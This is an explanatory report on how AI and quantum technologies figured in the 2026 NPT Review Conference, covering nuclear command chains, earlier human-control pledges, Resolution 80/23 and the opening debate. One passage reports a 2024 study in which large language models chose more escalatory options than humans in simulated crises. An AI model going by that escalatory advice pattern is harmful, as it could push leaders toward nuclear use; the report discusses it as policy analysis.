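# AI and Emerging Technologies at the 2026 Review Conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

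## The treaty, its review conferences and the place of AI in nuclear command

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement on who may hold nuclear weapons and what those states owe the others. It has been in force since 1970 and has 191 states parties. About every five years, the parties hold a Review Conference to assess how they are carrying out the treaty and try to agree on a text. The eleventh met at UN Headquarters in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 and, like the previous two, ended without an agreed outcome. Among other issues, states tried to agree on wording about artificial intelligence (AI), in particular on whether to promise to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Delegates usually discussed AI together with quantum technologies, hypersonic missiles and cyber tools, under the name "emerging technologies".

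### The bargain

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so only five of the nine nuclear-armed states take part in a Review Conference.

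The treaty's text, available from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, has eleven articles, five of which set out the bargain between the nuclear-weapon states and the other parties. Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, or to help others acquire them. Under Article II, the other parties promise not to receive or make such weapons. Under Article III, they also accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that civil nuclear material stays in civil use. In return, Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. Article VI sets no deadline, and much of the argument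 at Review Conferences is about how little it has achieved.

The treaty does not deal with computers, warning systems or how a government commands its own arsenal. The word "control" appears in Articles I and II, but only in connection with transferring weapons to others. Anyone who wants the NPT to address AI therefore has to rely on the preamble, which refers to the need to make every effort to avert the danger of nuclear war, or on Article VI. Amending the treaty is hardly practical, because an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors, and then binds only the states that ratify it. The remaining route is a text agreed at a Review Conference.

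### How a conference makes a text

The conference opens in plenary with addresses, including one by the UN Secretary-General, and a general debate in which governments set out their positions. Three Main Committees then do the detailed work. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces the agenda and the draft rules of procedure, which show how the committees divide the treaty. Main Committee I covers disarmament and the preamble's passage on the danger of nuclear war, Main Committee II covers safeguards and nuclear-weapon-free zones, and Main Committee III covers peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Each committee may set up subsidiary bodies on particular issues, normally open to all parties. States also submit non-binding working papers. The President of the conference, in 2026 the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, draws on all of this to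 assemble a draft outcome document and revises it as delegations object.

The conference's rules allow it to vote, but Rule 28 requires delegates to make every effort to reach consensus on matters of substance first. If they fail, the President defers the vote for 48 hours and tries again to reach agreement. After that, a two-thirds majority of those voting can adopt a text, provided it includes a majority of the states taking part. The parties have never used this procedure to adopt an outcome document over an objection, because a disarmament text passed against the will of the states that own the weapons would commit only the other states. In practice, one objection is therefore enough to stop adoption. Because the outcome document is a package, a dispute over one country's nuclear programme can also block agreed language on an unrelated subject.

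An adopted text would not change the treaty. Article VIII gives a Review Conference the task of reviewing the treaty's operation, while amendments follow the separate procedure described above. A sentence about human control of nuclear weapons in an outcome document would be a political commitment. No inspector would check it, a government could depart from it without breaking a treaty rule, and it would not apply to the four nuclear-armed states outside the five. Still, the 2026 agenda directs delegates to take into account what the parties agreed in 1995, 2000 and 2010, so language adopted once tends to serve as a standard for decades, and lawyers can cite it as evidence of how the parties interpret the treaty. If a conference agrees on nothing, the treaty stays in force. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that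 Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, made that point on the closing day in 2026.

### From sensor to launch

"Human control over nuclear weapons" can refer to control over a single decision or over the large system around it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), written by a retired US general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, separates the two. It uses "nuclear command and control" for the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, and NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications) for the equipment, procedures and people that carry it out. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. The head of state's choice, which is the part the public pictures, comes at the end of a process that may take days, or a few minutes if missiles seem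 to be on their way.

The process starts with satellites and ground radars that detect missile launches, and software has long been used for part of this work. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a technical primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes early-warning systems that use rule-based AI, meaning programs that follow fixed instructions. These systems identify a launch, calculate its trajectory and send the result to human operators for validation.

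In the next stage, assessment, officers have to decide whether the signals amount to an attack. Newer tools help by combining data. NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, has a system called Pathfinder that fuses feeds from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. The data previously sat in separate systems, and nobody saw all of it together. Machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following written rules, is well suited to this kind of work.

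The third stage is advice. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, treat strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting as distinct subsystems, and decision support and adaptive targeting both belong to this stage. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2025), sorts military decision-support software by function into systems that describe a situation, predict what will happen next, or recommend a course of action. Adaptive targeting would be an example of the last kind. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, imagines leaders with very little time receiving a menu of counterstrikes that algorithms have devised. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control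 Association, a Washington advocacy group, wants governments to rule out such software.

The next step is the decision to launch a nuclear strike. In France, Russia and the United States the leader alone can order one, while China may require the approval of a collective body. No nuclear-weapon state proposes to give this decision to a machine. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a study of the five nuclear-weapon states, found that all of them stress human oversight but could not determine how far they mean the same thing by it. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* similarly concluded that states in general support human control over nuclear decisions but have no shared view of what it requires.

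After the decision, the command system has to carry an authentic order to the launch crews and block false ones. AI will probably have a modest role here, such as predicting when communications equipment will fail. The larger worry is software that could connect warning directly to launch, so Kimball wants warning algorithms to stay physically disconnected from launch authority. The final stage is delivery by missile, aircraft or submarine. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed, so its autonomous operation would begin after the human order and might last a long time.

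How much AI is already in this chain depends on what one counts. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. But participants in a 2025 workshop of the Federation of American Scientists (2025) broadly agreed that AI was already in parts of those systems, mainly early warning and signals processing. Shanahan may have meant only newer, learning systems, while the workshop may have included older automation, but neither source makes this clear. The trend toward using AI is clearer. Mishra and Reiner note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI in this connection, whereas in March 2025 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, told Congress that his command would use it to speed up human decisions. His successor testified in March 2026, in a passage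 Kimball quotes, that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. That mission is broad, so the statement does not establish that AI is part of the launch chain.

### SIPRI's survey of three arsenals

*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), which SIPRI published two months before the conference, is the most detailed recent attempt to find out what governments are doing. It draws on open sources, many of them in Chinese, and compares what the three governments declare with what technical journals, companies and the press report about their weapons.

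The United States publishes far more than the others. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. This covers more than the launch decision, because "informing" includes warning and advice. The Trump administration issued no new review in 2025, and Saalman could not establish whether the 2022 wording still stands, although nobody has explicitly withdrawn it. For conventional weapons, US officials speak of appropriate human "judgment" over the use of force and resist the word "control", which to them suggests supervision until the moment of impact. They accept "control" for nuclear weapons. Aircraft and missiles that can carry either kind of warhead do not fit neatly into either category.

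China says much less about its command system. Its arms control white paper of November 2025 calls for human control over "relevant weapons systems" without singling out nuclear ones, which is looser wording than President Xi Jinping accepted in 2024. India says even less. A 2022 report by its defence ministry covers many military uses of AI without using the word "nuclear", and Saalman says that Indian envoys to the UN refused to discuss the subject with her.

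Saalman's evidence on the weapons themselves is uneven. Some entries are specific, such as OpenAI's announcement in January 2025 that up to 15,000 scientists at the US national laboratories would use its models, with nuclear security among the purposes. Others are inferences about what a system could do, such as that China's H-20 bomber "may have some level of AI inclusion" or that AI pattern recognition "would" improve the DF-26 missile's ability to hit moving ships. She found no explicit mention of AI in connection with the US Trident submarine missile, and the guidance of the land-based Minuteman III does not learn or adapt. The survey is a better guide to where AI might matter than to where it is in service. Saalman proposes that the three states discuss particular functions, such as reconnaissance or planning, because their general declarations are too vague and changeable to compare.

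### How AI could raise the risk

*The Algorithm and the Bomb*, by Nazir and Imtiaz, describes the classic false alarm of 26 September 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov's warning system reported five US missiles at its highest level of confidence. Procedure required him to report an attack at once, but he correctly judged the alarm false. AI systems that learn from data could produce errors of this kind in new ways. Developers have no real nuclear attack to train them on, so they must rely on tests and simulations, and an enemy can try to corrupt the data. Sethi's *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* (2026) includes a fabricated nuclear threat among the ways AI could set off escalation. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) treats the extent to which an AI system becomes a single point of failure, with nothing else to check it, as a key factor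 in the level of risk.

The second danger is that officers may not doubt their screens as Petrov did. Researchers call the tendency to accept a computer's output without scrutiny automation bias, and stress and time pressure make it worse. Opaque systems also make it harder for an officer to challenge a result, because he cannot see the reasoning behind it, but SIPRI's escalation paper notes that even someone who fully understands a system may have no time to check a particular result. It also cites a 2024 study of fictional crises in which large language models often chose more escalatory options than human participants did. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the study's results are weak evidence of how the newer ones behave. But a leader may still receive advice whose origins he cannot trace. Shanahan makes this point most forcefully. An intelligence summary may pass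 through several AI tools outside the nuclear command system before it shapes what a president believes, and errors can compound on the way. Requiring a human to make the final decision does not prevent those errors.

Russia and the United States keep some forces ready to launch within minutes, so that they could fire on warning, before enemy missiles land. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, and France has no launch-on-warning policy, which gives their leaders longer to discover a mistake. Where leaders have only minutes to decide, faster machine analysis can help if commanders use the time it saves to think. It hurts if they come to expect faster decisions, or if AI speeds up the conventional war around them. The participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop sensibly worried less about AI output that people can check at leisure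 than about output that nobody can validate and that is meant to support a rapid decision.

The fourth danger is that AI could help an enemy find a state's retaliatory forces, even if no AI is used in the nuclear system itself. Deterrence depends on the second strike, which is retaliation by forces that have survived an attack. Submarines at sea and missiles on trucks can provide it because an enemy cannot find them. AI can combine satellite images, signals and other data quickly enough to make them harder to hide. Sethi adds that it can also improve the targeting of whatever it finds. A state that fears for its retaliatory force may put it on higher alert, build more weapons or, in a crisis, fire first. This fear can lead a state to take such steps even when the technology falls short. Saalman reports that Chinese scholars were already expressing this fear in 2018 about American tracking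 of mobile launchers, and that a 2024 paper from the US Lawrence Livermore laboratory cited possible future detection of American submarines as a reason to explore road-mobile missiles as a supplement.

Whether tracking will get that good is disputed. Besides finding launchers, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a dispersed and hardened force at about the same time. According to SIPRI's escalation paper, the key retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states are likely to remain survivable in the near term, while smaller, less varied arsenals such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan are in more danger. On that view, the states most at risk from AI-assisted tracking are outside the NPT and would not be bound by anything a Review Conference agreed.

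### The case for AI in warning and verification

Some of the same writers think AI could make nuclear war less likely. Better sensors and analysis should mean fewer false alarms and earlier detection of real threats, and Shanahan, despite his warnings, expects AI to be highly valuable in weapon safety and security. In a 2018 report summarised by Saalman, two Chinese scholars at Tsinghua University argued that where governments distrust each other, more efficient reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information about what the other side is doing. But reconnaissance good enough to show that a rival's launchers are staying in their garrisons is also good enough to target them. Warning sensors that look for missiles in flight largely avoid this problem, so the case for AI is strongest there, provided people still have time to question the results and stay in the habit of doing so.

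Verification is closer to the NPT's daily work. *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* (Schiff and Ashtakala, 2026) describes how the IAEA already uses machine learning to analyse open-source information, detect nuclear material and process large datasets. It also describes detectors that could reveal undeclared reactors in places inspectors cannot go, by picking up the antineutrinos that reactors emit. Schiff and Ashtakala complain that NPT debates dwell on escalation and neglect these uses, though they concede that many of the IAEA's projects are at an early stage. Most of these tools also check the civil programmes of states without nuclear weapons. They would do little by themselves to verify that the five nuclear-weapon states were disarming, or that a person was still in charge of a launch system, which depends on software and procedures that satellites cannot observe.

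### What quantum technology could change

Quantum technologies use the behaviour of single particles to compute, communicate or measure. They were mentioned alongside AI at the conference, but they are at very different stages of development. The US Congressional Research Service judged in its *Defense Primer* (2026), updated in January, that most applications were not yet mature.

Quantum computing is the furthest from military use. A quantum computer works with qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. A large enough one would be vastly faster than an ordinary computer at certain mathematical problems, including those that protect much of today's public-key encryption, which lets two computers set up a secret channel without having shared a key beforehand. An enemy who could break this encryption might read military traffic or forge messages. Nuclear orders may be less exposed,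 because systems with keys distributed in advance are much harder for a quantum computer to attack, but governments do not publish which methods they use. Standards already exist for encryption designed to resist quantum computers. A SIPRI background paper from March 2025 described current quantum systems as error-prone and limited in scalability, and codebreaking on this scale is still a projection.

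Using quantum physics to secure communication links is further along. In quantum key distribution, two parties exchange a key encoded in particles of light, and anyone who intercepts the particles disturbs them in a way the parties can detect. SIPRI's *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies*, a July 2025 primer by the physicist Michal Krelina, reports that China and the European Union are already deploying such networks on the ground and by satellite. The technique protects the exchange of keys but not the computers at either end, so it would not address most of the dangers of AI in a command system.

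Quantum sensing could matter most for the nuclear balance, because sensors that register tiny magnetic disturbances might find submarines. Krelina's primer describes underwater detection and navigation without satellites as close to operational use. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's 2025 threat assessment, as reported in The Quantum Insider's *U.S. Defense Intelligence Flags Rivals' Growing Military Use of Quantum Tech* (2025), also describes quantum sensors and communications as advancing faster than quantum computing. Even so, these sensors are far from making every submarine detectable. China claimed in 2021 to have deployed a quantum radar and a quantum magnetometer for underwater readings, but Finabel (2025), a research centre for European land forces, found it unclear whether China has such a capability at scale and acknowledged that claims about quantum radar may be exaggerated.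 Quantum sensors could also help submarines navigate precisely without satellites, which would reduce their need to come near the surface for a position fix.

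## What states had agreed and proposed on AI and nuclear weapons before April 2026

No previous Review Conference had agreed on any text about AI. The last one to adopt a substantive outcome met in 2010, long before governments took up the subject. Delegates who met in New York in April 2026 could draw on other texts, including a pledge by three nuclear-weapon states, an understanding between two presidents and a new UN General Assembly resolution. All of these call for human control, but over different parts of the nuclear command system.

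### The 2022 pledge and the 2022 draft

On 29 July 2022, three days before the tenth Review Conference opened, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on using nuclear weapons. The wording is nearly identical to that of the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review and covers the same steps, from warning and advice to the launch itself.

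The paper does not mention AI. Its three sponsors described the pledge as consistent with long-standing policy, so it recorded existing practice and required no change. Because they did not define "critical" or "involvement", a government that let software filter its warning data could argue that it still complied.

The three states listed their pledge on human control among measures that they said the Review Conference could endorse. The list also included promises not to target other states, to give leaders enough time to decide in a crisis and to improve communication among the capitals of the five nuclear-weapon states. The conference's draft final document of August 2022 included close equivalents of those three promises as commitments by all five states, but not the pledge on human control. This was probably because only three of the five had made that pledge, in a paper whose first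 paragraph condemned Russia's war against Ukraine. Hotlines and non-targeting had a much longer history among all five.

Only half a sentence of the draft's disarmament commitments dealt with technology. The nuclear-weapon states were to "intensify regular dialogue" with one another and with the other parties on doctrines, arsenals and the causes of tension, "as well as on the potential implications of emerging technologies". This would have required them to discuss AI without accepting any limit on it. Another paragraph called on them to report on this and their other promises at later meetings. A separate recommendation, on safeguards, asked for regular evaluation of the inspection system in light of technological developments. Russia blocked the draft, mainly over its wording on Ukraine, according to Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go*, a commentary from the last days of the 2026 conference.

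### Biden, Xi and the positions of China and Russia

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed on shorter wording. As quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the resolution discussed below, China and the United States affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did so in the context of military AI, which the 2022 paper had not mentioned. China had not joined that earlier paper.

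The Biden–Xi formula also covers less than the 2022 wording. If software misread a satellite image, produced a false warning of incoming missiles and recommended a response, an order from the president would still satisfy the formula because a human made the decision. The 2022 wording would also require human involvement in the warning and the advice, where the mistake would arise, although a leader could still believe a false warning.

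The understanding was not a signed agreement, and Biden left office two months later. A new administration would normally set out its own policy in a Nuclear Posture Review. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies notes that the Trump administration has suggested it will not conduct one.

China has been less specific in its own statements. Its November 2025 white paper did not single out nuclear weapons, so its clearest commitment remained the one it made jointly with the United States. China also repeated at a preparatory meeting in 2024 that it would never use nuclear weapons first. That policy limits when a leader may order a strike, but it does not cover the machines used to provide the leader with warnings and advice.

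Of the five nuclear-weapon states, Russia had the least on record. In autumn 2025, the General Assembly resolution's drafters collected official affirmations of human control. They cited China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not Russia, and urged other states to make similar declarations. Russian officials may have addressed the matter elsewhere, since all five states stress human oversight in some form, but delegates had no comparable Russian statement to quote.

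The five nuclear-weapon states have met since 2009 in a forum with a rotating chair, where they could have turned their separate statements into a joint one. In January 2022 their leaders jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. According to the James Martin Center, that was their last agreed statement. Under the Chinese chair they focused on explaining their nuclear doctrines to one another, and the British chair later added discussions of how each state perceives strategic risk.

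### The preparatory meetings of 2023, 2024 and 2025

Before each Review Conference, a Preparatory Committee open to all parties holds three annual sessions. The committee is supposed to narrow differences early, and since 2000 the parties have expected its third session to make every effort to agree on recommendations to the conference.

The 2023 session left no official summary of what states had said about emerging technologies or any other subject. The chair normally publishes a factual summary of the discussion as a working paper, which binds no state. Russia and Iran objected even to that, the James Martin Center reports, and the summary stayed out of the official documents.

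Akan Rakhmetullin of Kazakhstan chaired the second session, in Geneva from 22 July to 2 August 2024, and was able to publish his summary. The NPT Preparatory Committee's *Chair's summary* (2024) mentions AI once in its account of the disarmament debate. Some parties supported more work by the nuclear-weapon states on risk reduction, including measures to keep new technologies, such as AI and offensive cyber tools, from multiplying nuclear dangers. Some also wanted discussions of nuclear deterrence to give more weight to its dangers, including the unknown impact of "new and disruptive technologies". Neither passage mentions human control. The summary indicates how much support a view had by attributing it to "States parties", "many States parties" or "some States parties", and the view on AI had the lowest level of support. Rakhmetullin stated at the outset that the text was not agreed language.

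According to the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Summary record of the 16th meeting* (2024), the secretariat circulated a first draft of Rakhmetullin's summary on the evening of 31 July. He consulted the regional groups the next day, while the UN building was closed, and circulated a revision early on the final morning. Brazil's delegate complained that many revised paragraphs quoted individual nuclear-weapon states verbatim, while crucial parts of Brazil's own contributions were missing. Egypt's delegate said this pattern was familiar from past Review Conferences, where the first draft reflected the majority's views, the nuclear-weapon states applied intense pressure, and the second draft rolled back disarmament commitments. He asked Rakhmetullin to return to the first draft if he published the summary on his own authority.

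Egypt was a party to the dispute, but at least one of its complaints is accurate, because the published text contains arguments for nuclear deterrence that Egypt had called unacceptable. Neither country complained about AI, which was still a minor subject in 2024. The delegations' objections concerned deterrence, safeguards and the Middle East.

By the third session, held in New York from 28 April to 9 May 2025, some governments were directly discussing nuclear command systems. Schiff and Ashtakala report that Thailand warned of "catastrophic escalation" from AI in nuclear command and control, and that Brazil argued that integrating AI into these systems would raise the chance of nuclear use. Kazakhstan spoke more broadly of "miscalculation and misuse" of disruptive technologies. None of the three has nuclear weapons. The Stockholm Initiative, a group of non-nuclear-weapon states that favours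 gradual steps towards disarmament, was among a few delegations that also raised the use of new technologies in verification.

Harold Agyeman of Ghana, who chaired the 2025 Preparatory Committee, tried to get states to agree on recommendations. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee*, a collection kept by the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, lists a first set dated 5 May and a revised set dated 8 May. *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball, 2025), citing diplomats, reports that states also came close to agreeing on a separate package of proposals for improving the review process, until disputes among some of the nuclear-weapon states, including China, emerged on the last day. The recommendations failed because the deadlock over that package ended any further effort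 on them.

Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations* (2025) attributes the failure to a deeper cause, the refusal of the nuclear-weapon states and some of their allies to carry out their duty to disarm. That may explain why these meetings fail regularly, but the diplomats' account better explains why this one failed on 9 May. AI was not a cause in either account. The committee passed on to the Review Conference a date, a venue, a president and a procedural report. Do Hung Viet would have to draw any paragraph on AI from national statements and working papers, because the parties had not yet accepted any wording on the subject.

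### The General Assembly's resolution of December 2025

Mexico took the subject to the UN General Assembly in autumn 2025, where a text needs only a majority, so one objection cannot stop it. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* reported that more delegations than ever were worried about AI in nuclear command in the First Committee, which handles disarmament. It quoted Mozambique's caution that most safeguards "predate the age of algorithmic warfare". The committee adopted a resolution proposed by Mexico and other members, according to NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, describes the resolution as the Assembly's first attempt to deal with these risks.

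In Resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly "demands" that, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons, "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems", including those that integrate AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies to that effect, which should affirm that systems using AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons" and put that principle into operation. The Assembly also asks these states to inform relevant forums of what they have done, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security.

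The third paragraph calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and lists "meetings of parties to relevant treaties" among the places to develop them. That would include a Review Conference, although the paragraph does not name the NPT. The fourth paragraph puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026.

The preamble explains the worry in more technical detail than any earlier text. It mentions malfunction, intrusion, biased training data and "hallucinations" (confident but false outputs), and links them to shorter response times and accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. It also acknowledges that AI might improve the verification of disarmament. The preamble credits the promise about "informing and executing" decisions to France and the United Kingdom alone, although the United States had made it with them in 2022. The drafters gave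 no reason, but they may have doubted, as Saalman did, that the wording was still American policy.

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The UN General Assembly's voting record and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) both give these figures. The latter also names the nine opponents: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The First Committee had earlier approved the draft by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. Klare dates that vote to 6 November, but NHK had already reported it on 1 November.

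Six of the nine nuclear-armed states therefore voted against the resolution, including four of the five that belong to the NPT. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, which is not among the nine states that voted against it, must have abstained.

The opponents' reasons for voting against the nuclear text are hard to establish. The United States explained its position on the same committee's broader resolution on military AI, saying it feared the start of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Klare treats its vote on the nuclear text as consistent with that outlook, a reasonable but unconfirmed inference. The United States had voted for a similar broad resolution in 2024, before the change of administration.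 The United Nations' account of the December session lists the votes of Russia and the other opponents but does not give their reasons.

A general dislike of UN discussion of AI cannot explain the votes of France and the United Kingdom. Neither country opposed the broader resolution or abstained on it when the Assembly adopted it the same day by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Both had also promised human control themselves. They may have objected to the nuclear resolution's scope. Their pledge covers "actions critical to" a decision, which leaves them to judge what is critical, while the resolution demands control and oversight of the command and communications systems themselves. They may also have disliked a demand from states without nuclear weapons that they publish how they meet the resolution's requirements. In a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025) on the committee's nuclear-weapons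 texts, dated 31 October, France, the United Kingdom and the United States called the NPT the foundation for reaching a world without nuclear weapons and said they aimed to make the 2026 conference a success.

General Assembly resolutions of this kind cannot bind governments, whatever verb they use. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious move towards risk reduction, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with nuclear weapons and those without. The resolution's second paragraph has a further gap if "nuclear-weapon States" has its NPT meaning, because it then leaves out India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan.

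Supporters of human-control language could point to the 118 governments that had voted for the resolution. But the Review Conference works by consensus, so they also needed the five nuclear-weapon states, none of which had voted yes. Some of those states might still accept a sentence on human control, since three of the four that voted no had themselves suggested one in 2022 for the conference to endorse.

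### Expectations on the eve of the conference

In January 2026, Schiff and Ashtakala urged the conference to take up civilian uses of AI as well as military ones. Their examples included the IAEA's inspection tools and the nuclear power industry, where companies in South Korea and France, for instance, use AI in routine reactor operation, partly to diagnose mechanical faults. Schiff and Ashtakala wanted France, the United Kingdom and the United States to form an informal coalition with the Vienna Group of Ten, a group of non-nuclear-weapon states that works on safeguards and nuclear safety.

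The coalition's members would first promote the benefits of new technologies in their statements and working papers, to correct the impression that these technologies are only destabilising. They would then call for a technical dialogue at the conference on AI's implications for verification and non-proliferation. Finally, they would lead the creation of an "AI-Nuclear Safety Center" under an existing IAEA programme, which could train power plant operators in developing countries and support joint research.

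This agenda was diplomatically attractive because it offered something to developing countries and asked the nuclear-weapon states to give up nothing in their own command systems. But because it left those systems unchanged, it could not satisfy Thailand, Brazil or the sponsors of resolution 80/23, whose concern was who or what controls the weapons. Schiff and Ashtakala hoped that civilian technology might relieve pressure on the treaty as a whole. That was optimistic, since a dispute over Ukraine or Iran could still prevent agreement on the whole package.

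There were many such disputes. New START, the last treaty limiting the US and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran the same month. Arms Control Today's *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference* adds that China and France were enlarging their stockpiles and that the Trump administration had accused China of conducting a nuclear test in 2020 and threatened to resume American testing. Do Hung Viet told the magazine that the conference was "not in a vacuum", though he wanted an outcome document.

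Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, briefed reporters on 24 April, three days before the conference opened. According to UNifeed's *UN / Non-Proliferation Nuclear Weapons* (2026), the UN's summary with extracts from the briefing, she doubted that states would offer ambitious, detailed disarmament commitments. She thought a "shared sentiment of crisis" about the treaty itself might bring them together.

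A reporter also asked Nakamitsu whether the conference would discuss AI and nuclear weapons. IPS's *'Significant Stress' as UN Prepares for Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Conference* (2026) quotes her as answering that the integration of AI into nuclear command was "beginning to be discussed on different platforms", and reports that she mentioned further consultations in Geneva later in the year. The article also says that the NPT conference "may not be the forum" for taking the matter further, but it does not put those words in quotation marks, so they may be a paraphrase of Nakamitsu or the reporter's own conclusion. The UN's written extracts do not include the exchange. IPS also quotes her as saying that in nuclear command and control, "obviously humans have to retain oversight".

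## Guterres's call and the general debate, 27 to 29 April

On 27 April 2026, in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Eleventh Review Conference of the Parties*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to keep their existing promises under the NPT. He also asked them to lay the groundwork for the treaty to "evolve" to deal with new technologies, naming AI and quantum computing. Governments first responded in the general debate, which ran until 29 April. Several large groups of states called for human control of nuclear weapons, though they meant different things by it. None of the five nuclear-weapon states mentioned AI in its national statement.

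### What Guterres asked for

On existing promises, Guterres asked governments to recommit to disarmament and non-proliferation, reinforce the norm against nuclear testing, strengthen the IAEA's safeguards and agree on "the measures needed to prevent nuclear war". He wanted them to do this without caveats, conditions, delays or excuses. Most of the speech was about the decay of these commitments, and he noted that the number of warheads was rising for the first time in decades.

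Guterres devoted only a few sentences to technology. He told delegates that AI and quantum computing were adding new dangers to the nuclear threat. He said the treaty was not a relic "frozen in amber" and had to "grapple with the nexus between nuclear weapons and new technologies". Until states eliminated nuclear weapons, he said, the treaty had to ensure that "humanity never cedes control over their use". He added that it also had to widen access to the benefits of nuclear science.

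The NPT does not mention computers, and Guterres did not explain how it could ensure any of this. The only practical route was an outcome document, which would be only a political commitment. He proposed no working group, report or deadline, and did not say whether later talks should take place at NPT meetings or elsewhere. He did, however, treat the subject as a matter for the NPT. Three days earlier his disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, had told reporters only that various forums were beginning to discuss it.

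His demand about control is just as open to interpretation. Control over the "use" of nuclear weapons is closest to the Biden–Xi formula of 2024, and like that formula it need not cover warnings and advice. The verb "cede" also suggests a deliberate handover, which no nuclear-weapon state proposes. Shanahan worries that errors will pass through several AI tools before they shape what a president believes, but nobody hands over control at any point in that process. Proposals for human control differ on whether a leader in that position is still in control, and Guterres's sentence is compatible with either answer.

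Even the UN's news service slightly changed the meaning of Guterres's call. In *As warheads proliferate, decades old nuclear weapons treaty must evolve*, Lennon reported that Guterres wanted humanity never to cede control over nuclear weapons, but his speech referred to control over their use. Control over the weapons could also include how a state stores them, the command system that connects them and the missiles that carry them. Delegations negotiating a draft would treat those as separate commitments.

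Guterres did not explain why he named quantum computing, the quantum technology furthest from military use. He probably meant the term to cover all quantum technologies. He also presented AI only as a danger and did not mention its use in verification. Schiff and Ashtakala had criticized earlier NPT debates for the same omission.

Such vagueness is arguably reasonable in an opening speech. The Secretary-General is not a party to the treaty, and four of the five nuclear-weapon states had voted against the General Assembly's more exact wording five months earlier. A general sentence let him raise the subject without taking sides in that dispute. It also left anyone who wanted a paragraph in the outcome document to look to governments' proposals for the mechanism, the forum and the definition.

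### Which states took up the subject

Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026) lists the African Group, the Non-Aligned Movement and 19 individual states as having expressed concern about emerging technologies during the debate, in a summary that is not presented as comprehensive. Five of the states are African (Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Mozambique, Nigeria and Zambia), four are from Latin America and the Caribbean (Cuba, El Salvador, Guyana and Mexico) and seven are Asian (Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Myanmar, Sri Lanka, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Viet Nam). The other three are Malta, San Marino and Portugal, which is the only NATO member on the list.

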